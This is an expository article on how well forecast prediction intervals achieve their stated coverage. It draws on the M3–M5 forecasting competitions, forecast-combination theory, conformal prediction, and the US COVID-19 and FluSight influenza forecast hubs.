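By the time of M3, software could choose a forecasting formula for each series and attach an interval automatically. *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000) describes such a program, now usually known as ETS, and applies it to the M1 and M3 data. In R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, Hyndman recalls that the program's 95% intervals covered only 71% to 87% of the values in data not used to fit the models. He attributes the shortfall to sources of uncertainty that the formulas leave out, such as the possibility that the program chose the wrong model.

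Ellis (2016), in *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, tested automatic forecasts on M1, M3 and 1,311 series from a tourism forecasting contest. Coverage was closer to the stated figure for data recorded more often, as in Gardner's results. The ETS intervals achieved their stated coverage for monthly M3 series but fell short for quarterly and yearly M3 series and for M1 series at every frequency. For monthly and quarterly tourism series, they achieved at least the stated coverage.

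So the same program's 95% intervals were reliable on one collection of series and too narrow on another. The choice of program also mattered. On quarterly M3 data, forvis' *Accuracy evaluation* found that 90% intervals from an automatic ARIMA program tended to be too narrow, while those from ETS were more adequate.

### M4: two entries close to 95%

M4 was the first M-competition to score intervals from its entrants. According to MOFC's *M4 competition*, the organisers ranked entries by a scaled version of the interval score and also published how far each method's coverage was from 95%. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations*, give both figures for the yearly, quarterly and monthly series, which made up 95% of the contest. Lower is better in every column:

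| Method | Gap from 95%, yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All three | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl (1st) | 0.3 points | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 11.6 |
| Montero-Manso and colleagues (2nd) | 1.4 points | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Exponential smoothing (baseline) | 11.1 points | 1.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 15.0 |
| Fiorucci and Louzada (5th) | 16.4 points | 5.6 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 15.1 |

The smoothing baseline's 95% intervals contained about 84% of yearly outcomes. The published gap of 11.1 points between promised and achieved coverage has no plus or minus sign, but it must be a shortfall because coverage can't exceed 100%. Across all three kinds of series, the intervals contained about 91% of outcomes, which is much better than the methods tested on M1.

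Smyl reached 95% coverage by training a version of his hybrid network to produce upper and lower bounds that directly minimised the interval score. The network learned from thousands of series how far outcomes tend to stray from forecasts, so the method did not require the errors to follow a bell curve. His score was 23% lower than the baseline's, and the improvement was largest on yearly series, where the baseline's coverage was furthest from 95%.

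The runner-up, Montero-Manso's team, built its intervals much more simply. According to Wang and colleagues, it took a plain average of the 95% bounds from three methods: repeating the last value, repeating the last value from the same season, and Theta. The team had used machine learning to weight its point forecasts, but not its intervals. On monthly series, these intervals scored slightly worse than the baseline's (8.7 against 8.3), so the team owed its second place mainly to the yearly data.

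Only three entries had a better interval score than exponential smoothing. Far more entries beat the contest's main baseline for point forecasts, an average of three kinds of smoothing. Evidently, a team could improve its point forecasts without learning much about how wrong they might be.

### What combining intervals did

Averaging forecasts had helped in every M-competition, so several teams averaged their intervals too. Fiorucci and Louzada (2020) combined Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA in *GROEC*, giving more weight to the methods that had done better on past data. *A simple combination of univariate models* describes an entry that took the median of four methods' bounds and came sixth. Both entries finished behind plain smoothing on intervals.

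Ellis had pointed out in freerangestats.info's *Forecast Combination* (2016) that if the original intervals are too narrow, it isn't obvious that averaging them will help. Suppose one model gives 90 to 110 and another gives 110 to 130. Averaging the ends gives 100 to 120, which is as wide as each original interval, even though the disagreement between the models is a reason for more doubt.

Wang and colleagues tested averaging eight standard methods on M4's series. The plain average had an interval score of 16.2, worse than exponential smoothing alone at 15.0 but better than each of the other seven methods, so averaging is still useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which method will do best. Weighting the methods according to features of each series, such as the strength of its seasonal pattern, lowered the score to 14.2, but coverage of yearly outcomes stayed at about 83.5%. They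 advise caution in comparing their results with the contest entries because, unlike the entrants, they had access to the test data.

Ellis tried a more conservative rule that takes the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound from ETS and automatic ARIMA. In the example above, that gives 90 to 130. For 95% intervals on monthly and quarterly data, the rule gave better coverage than either program alone. On yearly data, even these intervals were too narrow in all three contests. The 80% intervals on seasonal data were too wide for M3 and tourism. One critic objected that a single bad model can ruin the result, and that the risk grows with each model added. The rule widens intervals according to how much the models disagree, which may not match the size of future errors.

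### M5: nine quantiles

M5 had a separate "Uncertainty" contest, in which entrants had to forecast nine quantiles for each of the 42,840 Walmart series: 0.5%, 2.5%, 16.5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 83.5%, 97.5% and 99.5% (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021, *The M5 uncertainty competition*). A quantile is a value that the outcome should stay at or below with the stated probability. If the 97.5% quantile for a product is 20, sales should exceed 20 on about one day in 40. The nine quantiles form a median and four intervals, with stated probabilities of 50%, 67%, 95% and 99%.

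The contest scored each quantile with the pinball loss. For a quantile with probability p, it is

loss = p × (outcome − quantile), if the outcome is above the quantile

loss = (1 − p) × (quantile − outcome), if the outcome is below it

If a forecast gives 20 as the 97.5% quantile of a shop's sales and the shop sells 25, the pinball loss is 0.975 × 5, or about 4.9. If the shop sells 15, the loss is 0.025 × 5, or about 0.1. The loss for a forecast that is too low is 39 times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount, so the best choice is a value that sales exceed only 2.5% of the time. Adding the pinball losses at the two ends of a 95% interval and multiplying by 40 gives the interval score.

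M5 averaged the losses over all nine quantiles, so the overall score is a weak guide to the tails. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and a forecaster knows it exactly. The four outer quantiles then produce only about 9% of the forecaster's total loss. Suppose a second forecaster has the right median but understates the spread so badly that the 95% intervals hold 78% of outcomes, as on M1. The second forecaster's average loss is only about 8% higher, although the score for the 95% interval alone is about 43% worse. A team could therefore improve its M5 score considerably by improving its middle quantiles while its extreme quantiles stayed poor. Anyone using a method to set safety stock, which depends on the upper tail, would need to see its results for those quantiles separately.

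Kolassa instead criticized the baselines. Several of them put a bell curve around the forecast, which makes little sense for a product that sells zero, one or two units a day. The lower quantiles can be negative, which is impossible for sales. He reran the analysis with six methods suited to whole numbers. Two of them took the quantiles directly from past sales. The first used all past days together, so its 97.5% quantile was the value that sales exceeded on 2.5% of those days. The second did the same separately for each day of the week. The other four methods fitted standard probability distributions for counts.

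| Method | Average loss, all 12 levels of detail | Single products in single stores |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history, by weekday | 0.428 | 0.310 |
| Raw history | 0.443 | 0.312 |
| Poisson with extra zeros | 0.798 | 0.327 |
| Poisson | 0.813 | 0.360 |
| Negative binomial with extra zeros | 1.236 | 0.312 |
| Negative binomial or Conway-Maxwell-Poisson | 1.872 | 0.349 |

Raw history did much better on average, but for individual products the best fitted distribution tied with it. The large differences come from the totals for departments, stores and states. The Poisson distribution does poorly there because its variance must equal its mean. For a total averaging 10,000 units a day, it implies a standard deviation of 100, or 1%, but a supermarket's sales change by far more than that on an ordinary weekend. The negative binomial methods did worst, and Kolassa suspects, but did not investigate, that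 this was partly due to numerical problems in fitting large counts.

The rerun is stronger evidence against unsuitable distributions than for raw history. Kolassa found his count methods competitive with the top 50 entries for individual products, but not for totals. To his surprise, the contest's ARIMA baseline seemed to beat his methods even for individual products, although it assumes a bell curve. He suggests that following changes in sales over time may matter more than restricting forecasts to whole numbers.

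### Intervals from human experts

People do not seem to set more reliable intervals than formulas do. Chatfield's review finds that analysts who forecast by judgment are generally overconfident and tend to set intervals that are too narrow. A 1996 literature survey he cites called the evidence on the accuracy and calibration of such intervals "not very encouraging".

Experts' models can also all fail together. Chatfield describes a study by the statistician David Draper of ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. Their forecasts and intervals often differed greatly, yet none of the ten intervals contained the actual price.

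Asking several people may help more when their errors differ. Park and Budescu (2023), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, apply this idea to intervals and note that the benefits of combining judgments are far better documented for single-number estimates.

### Checking a stated 95%

On this record, the 95% in an untested prediction interval is best read as the coverage expected if the method's assumptions hold. For business and economic series, actual coverage has often been between 70% and 90%, and lower for short yearly series. Applying the same correction everywhere would be a mistake, though, because the ETS intervals that were too narrow on M1 were wide enough on much of the tourism data. Coverage needs to be tested on data like the user's own, whether the interval comes from a formula, an economist or a language model.

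Forty independent forecasts can be enough to show that intervals are far too narrow. Over that many forecasts, calibrated 95% intervals should miss about twice, while intervals as narrow as Gardner's bell-curve ones would miss about nine times. A calibrated forecaster would have six or more misses in only about one in 70 such trials. Smaller shortfalls in coverage take many more forecasts to detect. The M4 baseline's 91% coverage would mean three or four misses instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

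The forecasts also have to be reasonably independent, and successive forecasts of one series often aren't. In Gardner's example, the trend of a quarterly series changed drastically just after the forecasts began. Five of the eight outcomes fell outside the bell-curve intervals, all because of that change. A firm that checks one product over eight quarters therefore has closer to one test than eight.

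Users can misread good intervals too. Chatfield points out that 95% intervals for each month of the coming year do not give a 95% chance that all twelve months will fall inside them. If the months were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one miss. So a single miss in a year is no reason to discard the method, and a budget that fails if any month falls outside its range needs wider intervals.

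A way to produce better intervals has existed since 1971, when W. H. Williams and M. Goodman fitted a method to the first part of a series, forecast the next part and recorded the errors. They then added one observation, refitted and repeated until the data ran out. They set their intervals from these forecast errors instead of the smaller errors on fitted data. Chatfield reports promising results on the number of business telephone lines in service, but Gardner wrote in 1988 that the procedure was so tedious that apparently nobody had published another application. A computer can now do the same work for thousands of series, and newer techniques such as conformal prediction also use recorded errors to set the width of intervals.

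Smyl's result in M4 is the strongest evidence from these contests that such training can work at scale. The coverage of his intervals was within half a percentage point of 95% on yearly, quarterly and monthly data. Those figures are averages over about 95,000 series, and the intervals may still have been too narrow for volatile ones, so a company with one volatile product would still need to check the intervals' past coverage for that product.

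## Theory: why simple methods do well and intervals come out too narrow

The textbook theory of economic forecasting assumed that the model describes the economy well and that the economy will keep working in much the same way. If both hold, the best-fitting model should usually forecast best, much as Priestley argued, and past errors should be a good guide to future ones. Hendry and Clements (2001) argue in *Economic Forecasting* that experience contradicted all of this. They assume instead that every model is wrong in many ways and that economies sometimes shift suddenly. These assumptions, together with the error introduced by fitting a model to a short series, explain many of the competition results.

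### Estimation error and cross-learning

Suppose a shop's monthly sales vary around a constant level of 100, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 5, and the forecaster has 20 months of data. Forecasting with the mean requires estimating one number. A more flexible formula might have ten adjustable numbers, which allow it to fit some of the noise. In ordinary regression, fitting k numbers to n observations makes the expected squared error about (1 − k/n) times the noise variance on the data used for fitting, and about (1 + k/n) times on new data of the same kind. The ten-number formula therefore fits past data better than the mean does, with a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 3.5 compared with 4.9, but it forecasts new data worse, with a typical error of 6.1 compared with 5.1.

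The main benefit of cross-learning is that it gives the forecaster more data for fitting the same formula. If 100 similar products follow that formula, the forecaster can fit the formula's ten numbers to 2,000 observations, and the typical error on new data falls to 5.01.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, make the argument more general with a standard result from machine learning. If a program picks one of M candidate formulas using N independent observations, and errors lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

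error on new data < error on past data + √[(ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2N]

With 1,000 candidates, 50 observations and δ at 5%, the last term is 0.33, which is too large to be much use. With a billion candidates and 5,000 observations, it is 0.05. A program that learns from 100 series at once can therefore search a far larger set of formulas with less risk of fitting noise. Choosing a separate formula for each series removes this advantage, because it amounts to one choice among M¹⁰⁰ combinations, which multiplies ln M by 100 along with the data.

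Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that cross-learning doesn't strictly require the series to resemble each other. A single function that takes a series' whole history as input can respond differently to different histories, so in principle it can reproduce any set of forecasts that separate models would make. They prove only that such a function exists, and a program may still fail to find it.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) ran a cleaner test in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*. They simulated 10,000 series that resemble M4's yearly data, with 28 observations each, and trained Smyl's winning hybrid in two ways. Trained on all the series together, it had an average scaled error of 3.00, against 4.46 for repeating the last value. Trained on each series alone, it lost most of that advantage, with an error of 4.29, and did worse than repeating the last value for the first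 period ahead.

The simulation also avoids a problem that may have affected M4. The M4 series ended at different, undisclosed dates, so a program trained on all of them might have learned about a recession from one series and used that to forecast another that ended earlier. This can't happen in the simulation, because its series are independent. But they all come from one kind of process, so they suit cross-learning unusually well.

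### Shifts in level

Now suppose that the first 19 observations lie near 100 and the last lies near 120, because a rival shop has closed for good. The mean of all 20 gives a forecast of about 101, which misses the next value by about 19. Repeating the last value misses by only about 7, entirely because of noise in the last observation and the next one. Without the jump, the mean would have been the better choice.

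| Forecast | Typical error, no jump | Typical error, just after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 20 values | 5.1 | 19.7 |
| Exponential smoothing, α = 0.3 | 5.4 | 15.0 |
| Average of the mean and the last value | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| Last value | 7.1 | 7.1 |

If more than about one series in 15 in the collection has just jumped like this, the last value has a lower average squared error than the mean. Smoothing adds little error when the level is stable and recovers quickly after a jump. Each new observation closes 30% of the remaining gap, so the shortfall goes from 14 to about 10, then 7, then 5. The mean would need 58 observations at the new level before it beat the last value.

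Hendry and Clements conclude that the successful methods in the competitions did well because they adapted, and that it "just happens" that many adaptive methods have been simple. For example, a straight line fitted to the whole history is simple but forecasts badly. Forecasting the change from one period to the next works better because a permanent jump in level affects only one of those changes.

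Many sophisticated economic models assume that certain quantities return to a long-run balance. If the balance itself moves up, the model treats the new level as temporary and forecasts a fall back to the old one, just after the data have jumped. Hendry and Clements cite a comparison at Norway's central bank in which extrapolation methods that fit the data poorly beat the bank's model up to four quarters ahead. The bank's model was more accurate at twelve quarters, where the extrapolations' larger random errors outweighed the advantage of their smaller biases.

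Forecasters can make such a model more adaptive by adding its latest error to the next forecast. This correction captures the shift if the level has just changed, but otherwise adds noise. Castle and colleagues tried a cautious version on M4 data, adding half the average recent error and capping the amount. It improved forecasts one period ahead for yearly, quarterly, daily and hourly series, but for monthly and weekly series the gains and losses were similar.

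Adapting helps only after a shift has shown up in the data. Hendry and Clements find that adaptive and non-adaptive models do equally badly, on average, when the shift comes after the forecast. The simplest methods also do not always perform best. Hendry and Clements cite a 1999 study by the economists James Stock and Mark Watson, which found that no-change forecasts did relatively poorly.

### Why averaging works, and why equal weights are hard to beat

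Suppose two forecasts are unbiased, meaning that neither is too high or too low on average. Their errors have variances a² and b² and correlation r. If the forecaster gives the first a weight of w and the second 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)r × a × b

With equal variances and equal weights, this reduces to

variance of the average = variance of one forecast × (1 + r)/2

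Averaging two equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.5 cuts the error variance by a quarter and the typical error by 13%. At r = 0.9 the typical error falls by only 2.5%, because their errors are mostly the same. If every pair of forecasts has r = 0.5, averaging five cuts the typical error by 23%, and averaging more can't cut it by more than 29%.

These figures are realistic. *Combining forecasts* reports 30 empirical comparisons in which equal-weight averages reduced error by about 12.5% relative to the typical individual forecast, with a range from 3% to 24%. A user who already knows which forecast is best may gain less. If one forecast has a typical error of 5, the other 10, and the correlation r between their errors is 0.5, the plain average has an error of 6.6 and the best weight for the worse forecast is zero.

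A plain average of forecasts often does better than a combination whose weights are estimated from past errors. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to error in estimating the weights from limited data. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, add that estimated weights can bias the combination even when every forecast in it is unbiased, because the weights and the forecasts usually come from the same data.

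Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if ideal weights would improve little on equal ones. According to *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025), estimating weights for m forecasts from T past outcomes raises the expected squared error by a proportion of about (m − 1)/T, even under favorable conditions. Suppose two forecasts have typical errors of 5 and 5.5, with a correlation of 0.5. The ideal weights are about 59% and 41%, but using 50% for each raises the squared error by only 1.2%. Estimated weights would therefore need more than 82 past outcomes, or over twenty years of quarterly forecasts, to beat equal weights.

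Elliott and Liao also compared the two approaches on American GDP forecasts, using 6,648 groups of three professional forecasters who had all covered more than 40 of the same quarters. Plain averaging did better in about half of the groups on data not used to set the weights, which makes it a good default but not always the best choice. They find that when ideal weights would help a lot, the best approach is to drop some of the forecasts and average the rest.

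Some researchers dispute the estimation-error account. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that uncertainty from fitting the underlying models can hide even large differences due to the weights, so standard tests can't tell the weighting schemes apart. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews a related proof that estimating the weights adds no bias or variability in large samples, and notes that this conflicts with the result of Claeskens and colleagues. The conflict may matter little to someone with only twenty past forecasts, because the proof applies to large samples.

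The M4 runner-up did well with estimated weights. This fits the estimation-error explanation, because learning weights from many series at once greatly reduces the error in estimating them.

Averaging also protects against level shifts (third row of the table above). *Pooling of Forecasts* (Hendry and Clements, 2002) shows that an average can beat even the best single model when the models are wrong in different ways, and that this is likely when levels shift.

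### What standard intervals leave out

Hyndman's R-bloggers post lists four sources of uncertainty in a forecast from a time series:

- random noise;
- error in the model's estimated numbers;
- the choice of model;
- whether the process that produced the past will continue.

Standard intervals generally allow only for the first. In the earlier example, the ten-number formula has a typical error of 3.5 on past data and 6.1 on new data, so a nominal 95% interval built from the past errors would contain only about 74% of new outcomes. Correcting the noise estimate for the ten fitted numbers raises this to 89%, and the rest of the shortfall comes from error in the fitted numbers themselves. For the mean of 20 observations, the shortfall is negligible.

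Intervals come out even narrower when software tries many formulas, keeps the one that fits best, and then computes the interval as if that formula had been chosen in advance.

A shift can do far more damage than either. In the level-shift example, a forecaster who used the mean and knew the noise exactly would give a 95% interval from about 91 to 111, but the next value would fall inside it only about 4% of the time. Castle and colleagues found signs of such shifts in M4. When they fitted their model to the yearly and quarterly series, the errors followed a bell curve in the middle but had too many extreme values, which they connect to occasional breaks in economic data. They had to widen their intervals to compensate.

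### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from recorded forecast errors, without assuming a bell curve or even that the model is any good. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe the common "split" version. For a 95% interval it works like this:

1. Fit any forecasting model to one part of the past data.
2. Use the model to forecast the remaining cases, say 99 of them, and record the size of each error.
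3. Sort the errors and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 12.
4. For a new case, give the model's forecast plus or minus 12.

The new error has 100 possible ranks among the 99 old ones. If each rank is equally likely, the new error has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest, so the interval has a 95% chance of containing the outcome. This is true even for a poor model, although its intervals will be wide.

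The ranks are equally likely only if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Time series often violate this. If a model always forecasts 100 and its 99 recorded errors all come from before the jump to 120, the interval will be roughly 90 to 110 and contain about one in 50 of the outcomes after the jump. Even when the cases are exchangeable, the guarantee is an average over all of them, like the coverage figures from M4, and need not hold for each product.

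Gibbs and Candès drop the assumption of exchangeability and adjust the intervals after each outcome:

next allowed miss rate = current allowed miss rate + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 10% and the paper's γ of 0.005, a miss lowers the allowed miss rate from 10% to 9.55%, which widens the next interval. Each hit raises the rate by 0.05 percentage points, so nine hits cancel one miss.

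Gibbs and Candès prove that the adaptive method's long-run share of misses approaches the target however the data behave. At these settings, the gap between that share and the target after T forecasts is at most about 181/T, so guaranteeing a gap of no more than one percentage point takes about 18,100 forecasts, or more than seventy years of trading days. This is a worst case, and the method did much better on real data. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with both the adaptive and the fixed method using the most recent 1,250 trading days of errors. The fixed method's coverage strayed far from 90% in four cases, which they chose to display because it had clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90% for all 12 stocks.

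However, they measured coverage over two-year windows, and the theorem also concerns averages over time. If intervals cover 40% of outcomes during a crisis that fills a tenth of the record, and 95.6% the rest of the time, their average coverage is 90%. A bank that needs its intervals most in a crisis can't rely on that average.

### Which of these explanations the contests test

The contests give the most direct support to averaging, because organisers could score each average against the methods that went into it. Estimation error is largest in short series and, as the theory implies, Gardner's intervals had their worst coverage on M1 series with fewer than 20 observations. The M5 evidence on cross-learning is less clear, because the leading teams also had outside information and the contest did not require anyone to run the same method with and without shared data.

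The level-shift explanation is plausible but was largely fitted to results that were already known. The main rankings mix series that had just shifted with series that hadn't. A better test would separate the two and check whether adaptive methods gained most on the shifted series and lost to steadier methods on the others.

M4 and M5 could not test the adaptive conformal guarantee, because entrants made their final forecasts from a single starting date and never saw an outcome in time to adjust. The competitions also provide little evidence about shifts that hit every series at once. Averaging and cross-learning both depend on errors partly cancelling, but in an epidemic thousands of related series can jump together.

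## Live forecasts when conditions changed: epidemics and AI progress

Forecasters had almost no past data on COVID-19, and the factors driving the epidemic kept changing as governments imposed and lifted restrictions, people changed their behavior and new variants spread. They use the term "regime change" for a shift after which past patterns no longer hold. Dozens of teams in the United States published forecasts of the epidemic every week, before the outcomes occurred, so their record shows how live forecasts performed under conditions that most competitions lack.

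### How a forecast hub works

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. By May 2022, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, it had collected over 92 million separate predictions from 110 models. Some models were mechanistic, meaning that they tracked how infection passes through a population. Others extrapolated recent counts with statistics or machine learning. The hub repeated the same steps every week:

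1. Each team submitted a file in a common format. For deaths, it gave 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for each state and each of the next four weeks.
2. The organisers made a baseline forecast. Its median for every coming week was the latest weekly count, and its spread came from past week-to-week changes.
3. They built an ensemble, a combination of the teams' forecasts, by taking the median at each quantile level. If five teams put the 97.5% quantile for a state at 210, 240, 250, 300 and 900 deaths, the ensemble's value was 250. The plain average, which the hub used until July 2020, would have been 380.
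4. Once the outcomes were known, they could score every file with the weighted interval score.

In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) divide each model's score by the baseline's, after adjusting for the different weeks and places that teams skipped. A relative score of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline.

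Teams submitted or changed 6% of the files more than a day after the deadline, though each attested that it was only fixing a coding error and had used no newer data. The hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every way policy and behavior might change, but most teams assumed a particular course of events, which can make intervals too narrow.

### Deaths: most models beat the baseline

Cramer and colleagues compared 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. Eighteen of them, including the ensemble, beat the baseline. The ensemble ranked first, with 39% less error than the baseline.

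| Model | Relative score | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble (1st) | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes (2nd) | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm (3rd) | 0.64 | 47% | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 9% | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 (last) | 3.17 | 46% | 87% |

The ensemble barely beat the best single models, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which models those would be. For any given state and week, the ensemble was the least likely model to make the best forecast. Still, it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time, and it was the only model that beat the baseline in every location.

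Only three of the 28 models had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes. The baseline's intervals contained 88%, a higher share than for 24 of the other 27 models. Most teams predicted deaths better than the baseline did, but understated how wrong they might be.

The ensemble's 90% coverage is an average over calm and turbulent weeks. When Cramer and colleagues looked at individual waves, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes in North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. The researchers chose these waves afterwards, and they warn that scoring only dramatic periods can reward a model that always predicts dramatic change.

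### Cases: most models lost to the baseline

Forecasts of new cases did much worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million of them, made between July 2020 and December 2021. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states, and 11 did so for the country as a whole. (The paper's abstract states that most case forecasts beat the baseline, which these counts contradict.)

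Coverage, the share of actual case counts that fell inside the 95% intervals, dropped below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts had coverage below 50% across the states and territories. Nearly all teams had their best coverage in the lulls between waves. Coverage was also mostly below 95% at peaks and during declines. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, the actual counts fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most locations at every horizon from one to four weeks.

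Deaths were easier to forecast than cases because they follow cases by several weeks, while case forecasters had no comparable early signal. Of the 28 death models, 24 used case counts as an input, so they could use a rise in cases to predict a coming wave of deaths.

### Europe and recent influenza seasons

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control started a similar hub in 2021. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* describes its weekly forecasts of cases and deaths for 32 countries, each expressed as 23 quantiles. The hub also included a last-value baseline and an ensemble, which the agency used in its public communication. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports a preregistered study of 15 models in those two countries from January to April 2021. Many but not all of the models beat the baseline, and ensembles did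 very well compared with single models. Restrictions were fairly stable during those months, which made forecasting easier than before, but the teams still struggled to predict the rebound in March, when the Alpha variant spread.

Influenza should be easier, since it returns every winter and forecasters have decades of data. The CDC has coordinated influenza forecasts since 2013 in a contest called FluSight, which now asks for weekly hospital admissions. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, give results for three seasons. For states and territories they were:

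| Season | Baseline's error removed by the ensemble | Ensemble's 95% coverage | Baseline's 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 27% | 81% | 68% |
| 2023–24 | 26% | 92% | 86% |
| 2024–25 | 40% | 91% | 78% |

The ensemble's advantage over the baseline was largest in the 2024–25 season, even though that season had several peaks and rapid changes. The ensemble's average score worsened from 43 to 75 between the last two seasons, but the baseline's worsened more, from 57 to 125. A skill score can therefore improve in a year when the forecasts miss by more, so a hospital planner also needs to see the raw errors.

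Turning points remained difficult to forecast. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that the ensemble beat 27 of 28 models in 2023–24, and the baseline beat nine. But coverage was lowest in the week admissions peaked, and the ensemble's 50% intervals missed both the rise in November and the fall in January. The *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, found that teams' 95% intervals for influenza and COVID-19 were systematically too narrow in 2024–25.

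The 2025–26 season also differed from what experts expected. In August 2025 the CDC published an outlook for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, a virus most dangerous to infants and old people. The combined peak fell within the expected range, but CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* reports that the individual diseases did not behave as expected.

Traders on prediction markets did not do better than the modelers that winter. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compared 16 markets on cumulative influenza hospitalizations with the FluSight entries. The markets ranked at the 17th percentile. The best mixture of market prices and the FluSight ensemble gave the markets no weight. Sixteen markets on one disease in one season are a small sample, and successive cumulative totals overlap heavily.

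### Whether machine learning did better

For most of FluSight's history, machine learning had no advantage. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* finds that statistical models generally beat both mechanistic and machine-learning models in the earlier seasons, when teams forecast influenza-like illness. Since the contest switched to hospital admissions, no type of model has been consistently better. Teams that had taken part for more years tended to be more accurate, though this may be partly because weak teams dropped out.

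A single result can easily mislead. The most accurate COVID-19 case forecasts came from LNQ-ens1, a combination of three machine-learning models whose developers set the weights by hand each week. In every phase of the epidemic, its prediction intervals contained the actual case counts about as often as stated. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so LNQ-ens1 was never tested on the Delta or Omicron waves.

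*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes Influpaint, which uses the kind of neural network behind many image generators. Influpaint ranked 24th of 27 models in 2023–24 and first of 36 in 2024–25. Those rankings use raw errors, so states with many admissions count for more. On the relative score, it ranked 11th in 2024–25. The developers improved the algorithm between the two seasons, so it is unclear how much of the jump came from a better model and how much from a season that suited it.

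The strongest result for AI comes from 2025–26. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) had a language model write forecasting programs, test them and build further versions. They had already tried this kind of system on past seasons, but this time they submitted live forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV. They averaged the forecasts of programs that used a variety of methods, and the combined forecasts consistently matched or beat the CDC hubs' own ensembles.

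Google Research (2026), which developed the system, reports that its entries ranked at or near the top of the public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19. Nicholas Reich, who runs those leaderboards, is a consultant to the project and a co-author of the paper. RSV has no public leaderboard, so the company relied on its own analysis. The conflict of interest matters less in a live test than it would in a backtest. A bigger limitation is that the record covers only one season.

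The FluSight ensemble combines models from about thirty teams. Google's system came close to or exceeded the ensemble's performance without needing that many teams to write its models. But Google's system also averages many different methods, so its success does not show that machine learning is better than statistics for modeling an epidemic.

### Lag, width and ranking

When conditions change, the central forecast can lag behind events, the prediction interval can fail to widen, and the ranking of methods can change. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

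The lag appeared in every major COVID-19 wave. Teams predicted too few deaths and cases while the numbers were rising and too many while they were falling. Lopez and colleagues found that teams most often predicted an increase in cases for weeks that turned out to be the peak. Averaging the forecasts can't remove this error, because most teams make it in the same direction at the same time. Data that change sooner can reduce it, as case counts did for forecasts of deaths.

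A forecast can lag and still be useful if its interval is wide enough. Suppose a state had 1,000 cases last week and will have 2,000 next week. A team that notices the growth forecasts 1,400, with a 95% interval from 1,200 to 1,600. The baseline forecasts 1,000, with an interval from 200 to 1,800. The team's central forecast is closer, but it loses badly on the interval score:

- team: 400 + 40 × 400 = 16,400
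- baseline: 1,600 + 40 × 200 = 9,600

Lopez and colleagues found that in the real forecasts, a baseline that always predicted no change beat most teams even when cases were rising or falling, and only because it allowed for more uncertainty. Those teams could have improved their scores by widening their intervals to match their past errors, without learning anything new about the virus.

Changes in ranking make it hard to use past performance to choose which forecasts to trust. In the COVID-19 death forecasts, only the ensemble and UMass-MechBayes were among the top three in three of the epidemic's four phases. Frutos and colleagues tested whether it helps to give more weight to teams with good recent scores. They reweighted the original live influenza forecasts afterwards, using only scores that would have been available at the time.

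| National forecasts: error compared with the unweighted median | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by the past 2 weeks | +132% | −1% | −20% |
| Median, weighted by the past 6 weeks | −3% | −9% | +8% |

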